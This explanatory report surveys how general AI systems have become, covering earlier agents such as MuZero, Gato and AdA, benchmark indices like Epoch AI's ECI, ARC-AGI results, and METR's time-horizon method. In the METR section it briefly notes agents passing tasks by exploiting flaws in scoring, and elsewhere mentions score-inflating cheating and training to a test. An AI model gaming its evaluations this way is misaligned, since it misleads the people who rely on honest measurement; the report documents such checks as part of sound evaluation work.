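AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, didn't need to be given the rules either. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it to predict only what it needed for planning: the reward, the likely outcome and the best next move. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set a new record across 57 Atari games. This made the method more general, since most real problems don't have known rules, but MuZero still used different weights for each game.

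In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) applied the DreamerV3 algorithm, with one fixed configuration, to more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft. It outperformed many algorithms that experts had designed or tuned for a particular kind of task. But each task had its own agent, which learned a world model from its own experience and practised inside it. Hafner and colleagues list a single world model covering many domains as a goal for future research.

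DreamerV3 can learn from scratch in an environment that nobody has written about, a kind of generality that LLMs lack. But it has to start again for every new task. In Minecraft, its agents learned to find diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play. An experienced human player takes about 20 minutes to find one.

### Long sequences of actions before LLMs

The claim about long tasks is the easiest to refute. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes, during which the system chose about 20,000 actions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) compares this with about 80 moves in a chess game and 150 in Go. OpenAI then let the public play against the system, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games,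 counting those its opponents abandoned.

This ability was limited to one game and did not quite cover all of it. The system could handle 17 of the 117 characters, and ordinary code made some decisions, such as the order in which to buy items. Over ten months of training, engineers performed more than twenty "surgeries" on the network to adapt it to new versions of the game or changes in their own code.

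DreamerV3's Minecraft episodes were even longer, at up to 36,000 steps. To reach a diamond, a player has to obtain twelve items by gathering materials and making tools, using earlier items to get later ones. DreamerV3 was the only algorithm in the comparison to find a diamond. However, Hafner and colleagues made the game somewhat easier by changing how blocks break, because their agent would have struggled to hold a key down long enough.

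But a high step count can make a system seem to plan further ahead than it does. DreamerV3 multiplies the value of a future reward by 0.997 for each step of delay, so a reward 1,000 steps away, or 50 seconds of play, counts for only 5% as much as an immediate one. The agent could still find diamonds because it earned rewards along the way, but rewards twenty minutes away had little effect on its actions.

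AlphaFold handles longer tasks than any of these agents when measured by human time, since determining one protein structure experimentally takes months to years, according to Jumper and colleagues. But its predictions don't involve a long chain of dependent decisions. Of these systems, OpenAI Five and DreamerV3 are the precedents for long tasks that do, though researchers tested each on the same game it had practised.

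### GPT-3 and tasks described in words

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, was the turning point for breadth. Until then, language models had usually needed further training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples to do a new task well. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether GPT-3, a network of 175 billion weights, could do new tasks well without that training. Without changing its weights, they gave it an instruction alone, an instruction and one example, or as many examples as would fit in its input, typically 10 to 100.

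On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score matched or beat those of systems that were trained for the task and, like GPT-3, could not look anything up. On questions about a passage of text, GPT-3 scored 85 points, compared with 55 for its 2019 predecessor. It could also unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic and use an invented word after reading its definition once. Across 42 benchmarks, examples helped large models more than small ones, which suggests that larger models were better at picking up a task from their input.

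GPT-3's results were uneven, with poor scores on some reading comprehension tests and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some test questions had probably appeared in its training text, though Brown and colleagues found that this made little difference on most tests. They also left open whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks or recognising ones it had seen in training. The distinction matters less to users than to theorists, because either way users could now get the model to do a task by describing it in a sentence instead of training it further.

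In 2020, however, GPT-3 was not competent at long tasks, because its input and output together had to fit into 2,048 word fragments, or around 1,500 English words, and it had no tools. A system had already handled long sequences in 2019, but it lacked breadth. LLM-style systems combined that ability with GPT-3's breadth only later, when developers gave them longer inputs and trained them to act as agents.

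In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng agrees that LLMs are far more general than programs that play one game or predict house prices. But he thinks much of their recent progress has been piecemeal. To improve a model in a narrow area of medicine or finance, a laboratory may have to find or generate a lot of data for that area. To teach it to use a web browser, developers build many simulated environments. If Ng is right, part of an LLM's breadth comes from many separate pieces of training. That breadth is still useful, but it gives less reason to expect the model to succeed at work it wasn't trained for.

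### Gato and AdA

Gato, which DeepMind announced in May 2022, came closest to matching an LLM's breadth outside text. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes how one network with one set of weights was trained on 604 tasks. It could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. On more than 450 of the tasks, it scored over half as well as an expert, usually a program trained for that one task.

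Gato's breadth somewhat reduced its skill. It reached the average human score on 23 Atari games, whereas a network of the same design and size, trained only on Atari, did so on 44. In conversation, its replies were often superficial or wrong. It was also poor at taking on new tasks. Reed and colleagues had hoped it could learn a task from a demonstration in its input, but the input was too short to hold enough of one, so they had to retrain it. Every stacking demonstration in its original training had put a red block on a blue one. To teach it to put blue on green, they recorded 500 new demonstrations, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes. After retraining, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained only on the new demonstrations. The original training didn't help it learn a boxing game that looked unlike anything it had been trained on.

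Gato is an awkward counterexample because it is designed like an LLM. Reed and colleagues converted words, patches of images, button presses and the forces in a robot's joints into numbered units called tokens, and trained a transformer to predict the next word or action. Text made up only a small part of the training, so it is hard to call Gato a language model. But its success is evidence that the method behind LLMs works beyond language, rather than for a different method.

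AdA, a DeepMind agent from January 2023, is a better counterexample. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes how the Adaptive Agents Team trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulated 3D world, with no pre-training on text. Each task has a goal and some rules, which may be hidden, so the agent has to experiment to discover them. For instance, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, then the world resets, but the agent keeps its memory. AdA solved new tasks within minutes, about as fast as trained human players, without any change to its weights.

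AdA therefore shows that a system can learn to learn within a session without being a language model, though it did use a transformer as its memory. It could also take new goals as instructions, written in an artificial language that described the objects in its world. There were more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, but they all combined the same few elements. Narrow domains can also have very many combinations. *Learning to Play* puts the number of possible positions at 10⁴⁷ in chess and 10⁷¹ in shogi, and nobody considers a chess program broad for that reason. AdA could not have answered a question about history or sorted a list of names.

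| System | How people built it | Tasks | One set of weights for all? | New task from an instruction? | Length of a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN (1970s) | Hand-written rules | One field per set of rules | No learned weights | No | One consultation |
| Deep Blue (1997) | Hand-built scoring and search | 1 game | No learned network | No | About 80 moves |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Self-play, given the rules | 3 games | No | No | About 80 moves in chess, 150 in Go |
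| MuZero (2019) | Practice, without the rules | 60 games | No | No | As AlphaZero in board games |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Self-play | 1 game | Yes, for one game | No | About 20,000 steps, 45 minutes |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Text prediction | Dozens of text benchmarks | Yes | Yes, in ordinary language | About 1,500 words, including examples |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Training on known protein structures | 1 | Yes, for one task | No | One prediction |
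| Gato (2022) | Imitation of experts, plus text and images | 604 | Yes | No, it needed retraining | 20 seconds for stacking blocks |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | Practice inside a learned world model | Over 150 | No | No | Up to 36,000 steps, 30 minutes |
| AdA (2023) | Practice on many simulated tasks | Over 10⁴⁰ possible, in one world | Yes | Yes, in an artificial language | Repeated attempts of 10 to 40 seconds |

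The historical claim holds only in a narrower form. LLM-style systems were the first to accept an open-ended range of tasks in ordinary language, and none of the other systems in the table later combined this ability with long tasks in many different fields. But earlier systems had already acted over thousands of steps, done hundreds of tasks with one network, or learned a new task within a session.

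### World models, small networks and robots

In June 2026, ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) described world models as the next frontier for computer scientists who think language models are too limited. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese survey of the field, quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who complains that the term has come to mean everything today's AI lacks. She says nobody yet knows what such a model must represent, or whether representing the physical world would produce general intelligence.

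Predicting text may leave a gap here. In a 2024 study that 蒋 describes, researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. It gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to detour, as though it had learned the directions but not the map. This shows that good predictions don't guarantee a good model of the world. It is weaker evidence about a leading LLM, which is trained on far more than one city's taxi routes.

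One line of research builds world models that reconstruct what a camera would see. The latest Dreamer agent, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned to find Minecraft diamonds from recordings, without practising in the game. That matters for robots, which can't safely make millions of mistakes. The agent, which contains no language model, worked from screen images and controlled a mouse and keyboard in episodes of up to an hour. However, researchers labelled 20 subtasks in the recordings and guided the agent through a fixed sequence of prompts to reach the diamond, and the test covered only one game.

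LeCun prefers a design called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next, so it doesn't have to model details such as the movement of every leaf. The best-known example is V-JEPA 2, which his former colleagues at Meta released in 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of robot recordings, after which it could guide a robot arm to pick up and move objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. The core model contains no language model, and the researchers gave it goals as images. They attached an LLM so that it could answer questions about videos.

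The most prominent alternative to LLMs, the JEPA approach pursued by LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is still mostly a research programme. At a machine learning conference in July 2026, an AMI Labs speaker argued that JEPA has a structural advantage over world models that generate images, as 雷峰网 reports in *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. This is an argument about design, and confirming it would take results on many tasks. In September, the company's Michael Rabbat said it was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

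Small recursive networks compete with LLMs on abstract puzzles. In the first two ARC-AGI tests, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, published the Tiny Recursive Model, which drafts an answer and then improves it by running it through the same small network repeatedly. With only 7 million weights and no language model, it scored about 45% on the first test and 8% on the second, ahead of many far larger LLMs at the time. This is good evidence that such puzzles don't require an enormous network or any knowledge of language. But its training included the example pairs from the puzzles it would have to solve. Like AlphaZero, the method also produces narrow models, and Sudoku and mazes each needed a separately trained network.

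Some progress in robotics depends on LLMs, even though language ought to help least there, so that progress can't simply count against them. DeepMind's *RoboCat* (2023) followed Gato's training procedure to learn 253 tasks with several kinds of robot arm, using images rather than words to specify goals. People had to steer the robot through 100 to 1,000 demonstrations before it could learn some of the real-world tasks. Many later robot models contain a language model because they start from a network already trained on text and images. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) and Gemini Robotics (2025) work this way, as does Physical Intelligence's π0 (2024). Their designers wanted robots that could follow spoken or written requests and recognise objects missing from the robot's own training.

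### Unequal resources and tests made of text

LLMs have been trained with far more computation than most of their rivals. A common unit is the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Training a transformer takes roughly six operations per weight for each token processed. Gato had 1.18 billion weights and processed about 520 billion tokens, which comes to about 43 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and processed 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3,600. DreamerV3 learned Minecraft in nine days on a single graphics chip, using at most about 3 petaflop/s-days, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's total.

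Computing power alone doesn't explain breadth, though. OpenAI Five learned only one game, although Berner and colleagues put its training at 770 petaflop/s-days, about 18 times the estimate for Gato. That gap is somewhat overstated, because Gato's figure leaves out the computing power used to train the specialist programs it imitated. Still, what a system trains on clearly matters, as well as how long it trains.

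It is unclear what DreamerV3 or AdA could do with an LLM's budget. Hafner and colleagues trained six sizes of DreamerV3, from 12 million to 400 million weights, and found that larger versions scored higher and needed less practice. The largest was still less than one four-hundredth the size of GPT-3. Those results don't show whether the improvement would continue at larger sizes, or whether it would ever produce one agent that could do everything.

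LLMs also have an advantage in data. People had already put trillions of words online, covering almost every subject, before anyone thought of training an LLM on them. No comparable record exists of people's movements, or of what they do with a mouse and keyboard. This advantage doesn't show that LLMs have a better learning algorithm, but it counts in favour of them as the fastest route to general AI, at least until the text runs out.

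The format of tests also favours LLMs. All of GPT-3's benchmarks were text, so AlphaZero and DreamerV3 could not have attempted them. GPT-3 could not have played raw Minecraft either, because it could neither see the screen nor press a key. Voyager, a 2023 agent that called on a language model, did obtain items at a similar depth in Minecraft's technology tree to DreamerV3's, but Hafner and colleagues point out that it relied on game-specific software that provided high-level actions. Text-based tests are still reasonable for office work, most of which involves language, but they are a poor basis for concluding that LLMs are broader than other systems in every respect.

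Even with these caveats, the record supports the conclusion that training one network on very varied text produces a breadth that earlier methods did not, at the scales people tried. It is much weaker evidence about methods that nobody has tried, or has tried only on a small budget. LLMs lack a large-scale rival partly because they worked first and funding followed. A similar survey in 2019 would have made language models look unpromising too. OpenAI Five had just beaten the world champions at Dota 2, while GPT-2, the best attempt at doing tasks from a prompt alone, answered only 4% of the questions in a standard test correctly.

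## Tests of one model across many fields

Researchers usually measure a model's breadth by giving it exams in many subjects without retraining it for any of them. MMLU, a test released in 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions on history, genetics, international law and many other subjects. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Companies then stopped reporting the score. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% would suggest cheating.

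Once every leading model gets an almost perfect score on a test, researchers can no longer use it to tell the models apart, so they write a harder one. This makes progress hard to track over several years, because a model from 2020 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common.

### Combining many tests into one number

Scores in different subjects tend to rise together. A model that beats another at law questions will usually also beat it at chemistry and programming, so one number per model can roughly predict most of its scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this pattern to place models and tests on a single scale. The research group Epoch AI applies the method in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined nearly 40 tests when it launched.

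The formula comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. For a model with capability C and a test with difficulty D and slope α, it is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability (ECI) equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with the first ARC-AGI test. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while one with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%.

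Software estimates C, D and α together by finding the values that best fit all the recorded scores. This works even if no model has taken every test. Suppose an old model took tests 1 and 2, and a new model took tests 2 and 3. Their results on test 2 indicate how far apart the models are, and the software can then estimate how much harder test 3 is than test 1. This produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI reports the average with a 90% interval.

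Because only the difference between C and D matters, the scale needs two fixed points. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page comparing that model with its rivals, the highest ECI had reached 173 by late November 2026. A model with that score is 23 points above GPT-5 but not "15% more capable", because the scale's zero is arbitrary. GPT-5.2, which scores 155, ranked second among 151 models when OpenAI released it in December 2025 and now ranks 44th.

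Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, first appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since then. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. The older tests are of little use for tracking the trend much further, because at a score of 173 the formula predicts 99.7% on the first ARC-AGI test and 90% on WeirdML.

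A single number also hides differences between subjects. GPT-6 Astra topped the index in September with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. But Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives Astra 170 on mathematics tests alone and 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. Rankings depend on which tests go into an index. In OpenAI's own launch tables, Astra was fourth on the Intelligence Index, a similar measure from Artificial Analysis. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 led that index and GPT-6.2 Astra was second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

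A single score works even less well for comparing models with people. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy and postgraduate science questions nearly impossible, while many models have shown the opposite pattern, so one score can't rank people and models correctly on both kinds of task.

A newer model has typically been trained with more computing power and more practice in every subject its developer cares about, so its scores would rise together even if it had learned each skill separately. The shared rise is therefore not enough to show something like general intelligence.

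### Where the leading models stand

FrontierMath is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Problems in the first three tiers can take expert mathematicians hours or days, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), and Tier 4 is harder. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the test 32 times in October 2025, and the model solved fewer than half of the problems even when a success in any run counted. All the models Epoch AI had tried by then had together solved 57%. Todd put the best score at 94% by September 2026, and the best score on Tier 4 was 100% by late November.

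An audit found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's original questions, so Epoch AI issued a corrected set of 338 in June 2026. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose but the ranking of models stayed much the same. OpenAI paid for the test's development and has exclusive access to part of it, but this can't explain Anthropic's results. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 in June.

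Humanity's Last Exam, released in early 2025, contains difficult questions in subjects from chemistry to law. The best model at the time scored 13.4%, and Gemini 3.1 had reached 44.7% by April 2026. GPT-6 Astra was close to perfect at mathematics but came last on this exam in the same launch tables. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was second to Claude Fable 5.2 on a related test, HLE-Diamond.

The puzzles in the ARC-AGI series are meant to be new to the solver and to need no specialist knowledge. GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on the first of the two grid-puzzle tests and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Entrants in ARC Prize's annual contest, who must run their systems offline on limited hardware, have nearly caught up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the second test rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. A network of only 76 million weights, trained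 from scratch, scored 36%.

| Test | What people can do | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles) | People without training have solved every puzzle | 24% (contest winner, 2025) | 91% (contest winner) and 95.8% (GPT-6.2), late 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (interactive games) | People have solved every game | Under 1% (March 2026) | 81.2% with the standard harness (Claude Fable 5.2) and 100% with preserved reasoning (GPT-6.2 Astra), November 2026 |
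| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Experts need hours or days even for easier tiers | 32% (GPT-5.2, released December 2025) | 100% (November 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The questions span too many fields for one person | 13.4% (early 2025) | 44.7% (Gemini 3.1, April 2026) |

The human figure for ARC-AGI-3 comes from tests of about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. As a group they solved every game, though not necessarily as individuals. ARC Prize compares a model's efficiency with the median number of actions among players who finished a level. It originally used the second-best player, but one unlucky early choice could then dominate a score, according to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

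The gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores with the two harnesses is mostly due to memory. ARC Prize found that its score fell to 17.5% with the standard harness at low reasoning effort. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who devised the tests, thinks it is fair to use general-purpose settings available to every customer, but not software built for the test. The higher score is arguably the better comparison with human players, since they also remember what they were just thinking.

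Tests of this kind are running out. In May 2026 Epoch AI's Greg Burnham wrote that a new reasoning test must lack at least one of four features: being text-only, short, easy to grade, and something human experts do better than AI.

### Coverage or transfer

A model may do well on a test because its training covered similar problems, or because what it learned elsewhere transfers to problems unlike any it has practised. The difference matters for whether LLMs are a route to general AI, because developers have to pay for training coverage one field at a time.

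Andrew Ng's view that progress is piecemeal favours the explanation that models do well in many fields because their training covered those fields. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he points out that an LLM trained on the whole public web still struggled to use simple websites reliably, whereas people generalise more widely from far less practice. He doesn't deny that models transfer some of what they learn, and he expects piecemeal work to keep producing rapid progress. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) add in *We tried to automate Epoch* that developers sometimes train a model for a particular test.

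The differences between developers partly fit this view. Most generations of Claude have been better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than their overall ECI would predict. But these differences are only a few points, while the highest score on the index has risen 43 points since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Either developers have targeted almost every tested subject and improved them all at a similar pace, or much of the improvement is shared between subjects.

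Unfamiliar puzzles are a more direct test. Chollet (2026) designed ARC-AGI-3 to avoid language and outside knowledge, so that memorised facts would help little. That spring GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and concluded in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that the models often understood the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood the game as a whole. Skill at the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 didn't transfer well to ARC-AGI-3. In July GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the former but 7.78% on the latter.

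Scores then rose to nearly 100% within two months, which is consistent with both interpretations. People had submitted almost a million scorecards on the public practice games, so developers could have trained their models for the format. But the scored games were different, and a model still had to discover the rules of each.

In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes agents that used an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and scored 76% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without training any weights on the test games. The agents tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves, then saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs to files. Some practice with the format may still have helped, because one submission used weights that Frieder had improved by reinforcement learning.

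GPT-6 Astra did something similar. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols. It turned an unfamiliar game into a programming problem, and it had been trained extensively on programming. This looks like real transfer of programming skill, but it probably works best when the rules are exact. ARC Prize warns that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

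Another approach is to test a model on problems that arose after its training. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, so it built a version using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, on which Astra scored 39%. The newer vulnerabilities may also have been harder, so familiarity might not explain the whole drop, but the 39% is still better evidence of skill than the 100%.

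In September Epoch AI released a test of 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. All were unsolved as of August 2026, so a model could not look up the solutions. The software company MindStudio reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, while other models solved practically none.

Some results outside formal tests are far more impressive. In July OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture. It says that if a network stays connected when any single link breaks, it has a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. In November Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Faisal reports that ARC Prize also pointed to OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid pushed by an outside force. AI has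 also become common in less famous work. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

These proofs show that models can do more than repeat solutions from their training text. They are weaker evidence of transfer between fields. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning, so one would expect models to go furthest beyond human examples there.

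Models have done worse at learning from experience over many attempts. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether they improve at Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, as they play it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that they struggled to improve. The models tested predate GPT-6 Astra, so newer ones may do better, but the result fits Sutton's concern about continual learning.

The tests suggest that transfer occurs and has grown quickly in 2026, at least where a model can write down exact rules and check its guesses. Ng's account still seems right about much of the rest.

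### Whether jaggedness is shrinking

Jaggedness is a model's tendency to perform above human level at some tasks and well below it at similar ones. In July 2026, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol had just solved an open problem in mathematics but did very badly at puzzle games that members of the public could finish.

Part of that gap came from the way ARC Prize had run the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happened when the model could retain its reasoning and condense long histories. In one game where no leading model had got past the first of six levels, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with these settings. By September GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than the typical human player, so this example of jaggedness disappeared in about two months.

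Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in OpenAI's launch tables, but passed only 4.8% of its attempts at the professional tax assignments in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the best model on those assignments, passed 10.8%. The 50 assignments come with 1,789 files, and an agent has to search a client's records for issues the client may have missed. To pass, it must meet 95% of the grading criteria, so mostly correct work can fail. Surge AI also sells training data, which gives it an interest in finding weaknesses. The fair comparison would be with the pass rate of tax accountants graded the same way.

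Jaggedness does seem to be shrinking in the subjects that developers routinely test. The mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their overall ECI, a smaller gap than in earlier Claude models. GPT-6 Astra's scores for mathematics and software differ by six points, which is only about five months of progress at the recent pace. Some cheaper models remain much more uneven. In October, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3.

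Everything else is harder to judge, because developers work on weaknesses once a test has exposed them. The gaps that last longest are therefore likely to be in work that nobody has turned into a popular test. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November the writer Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the same month Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

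## Experiments that time people and AI on long tasks

Most exam questions are short, so even a perfect score shows little about how long a task a model can complete. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures this by giving the same tasks to AI agents and skilled people, and timing the people. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts.

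### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are single decisions, such as picking the shell script out of four files, which takes a person about three seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software scores every attempt.

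METR starts by timing people on each task. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these testers are professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and work as quickly as they can. The original study used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts at each task, which reduces the effect of one very slow tester. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. If METR has no usable timings for a task, a researcher or expert estimates its length.

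An agent then attempts each task several times, six in METR's current procedure, and staff check for runs that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Software fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The formula is the same S-shaped logistic curve Epoch AI uses for its index, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty.

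Suppose an agent succeeds in 12 of 15 runs on 15-minute tasks and 5 of 15 runs on four-hour tasks. Its odds of success (successes divided by failures) are 12/3 = 4 on the short tasks and 5/10 = ½ on the long ones. The formula sets the odds equal to (h/t)^β, so they shrink by the same factor each time the task length doubles. Between 15 minutes and four hours, the length doubles four times and the odds halve three times, so β is ¾. A 50% chance of success means odds of 1. Falling from 4 to 1 takes two halvings, which correspond to 2 ÷ ¾, or about 2.67, doublings of length. The agent's 50% horizon is therefore 15 minutes doubled 2.67 times, or about 95 minutes, while its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. The curve also predicts a 59% success rate on one-hour tasks, which the agent was not tested on.

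The software finds the curve that best fits the results of a couple of hundred tasks. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that a dozen variants of one puzzle don't dominate the fit.

A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 27 hours, not to how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things. METR tests mostly software, so the horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do half of all the intellectual work that takes a person 27 hours.

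GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From one hour to 27 hours

In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2 could manage only tasks that take a person a few seconds at most. They noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

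By January 2026, the best models were succeeding at most of the tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the horizon fell from 165 to 131 days. Part of the change came from the choice of tasks. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

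The new task set was soon too easy as well. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the set had only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

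METR then wrote harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

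A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. A seven-month doubling time therefore means 3.3-fold growth per year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, gives the same figure.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, models from 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Revised tasks, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
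| Revised tasks, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 report | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The same commentary predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers would be unable to keep increasing the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning. November's rate falls between the two January estimates, so it shows no clear slowdown.

Horizons measured on different sets of tasks shouldn't be treated as a single trend. A rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would imply a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice what METR reports. Most of this discrepancy disappears if the 12-hour estimate was too high. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of that estimate's interval, the doubling time would be just under four months.

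METR also tested models on work that no program can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who co-developed the "normal technology" view, told the magazine that he was not surprised.

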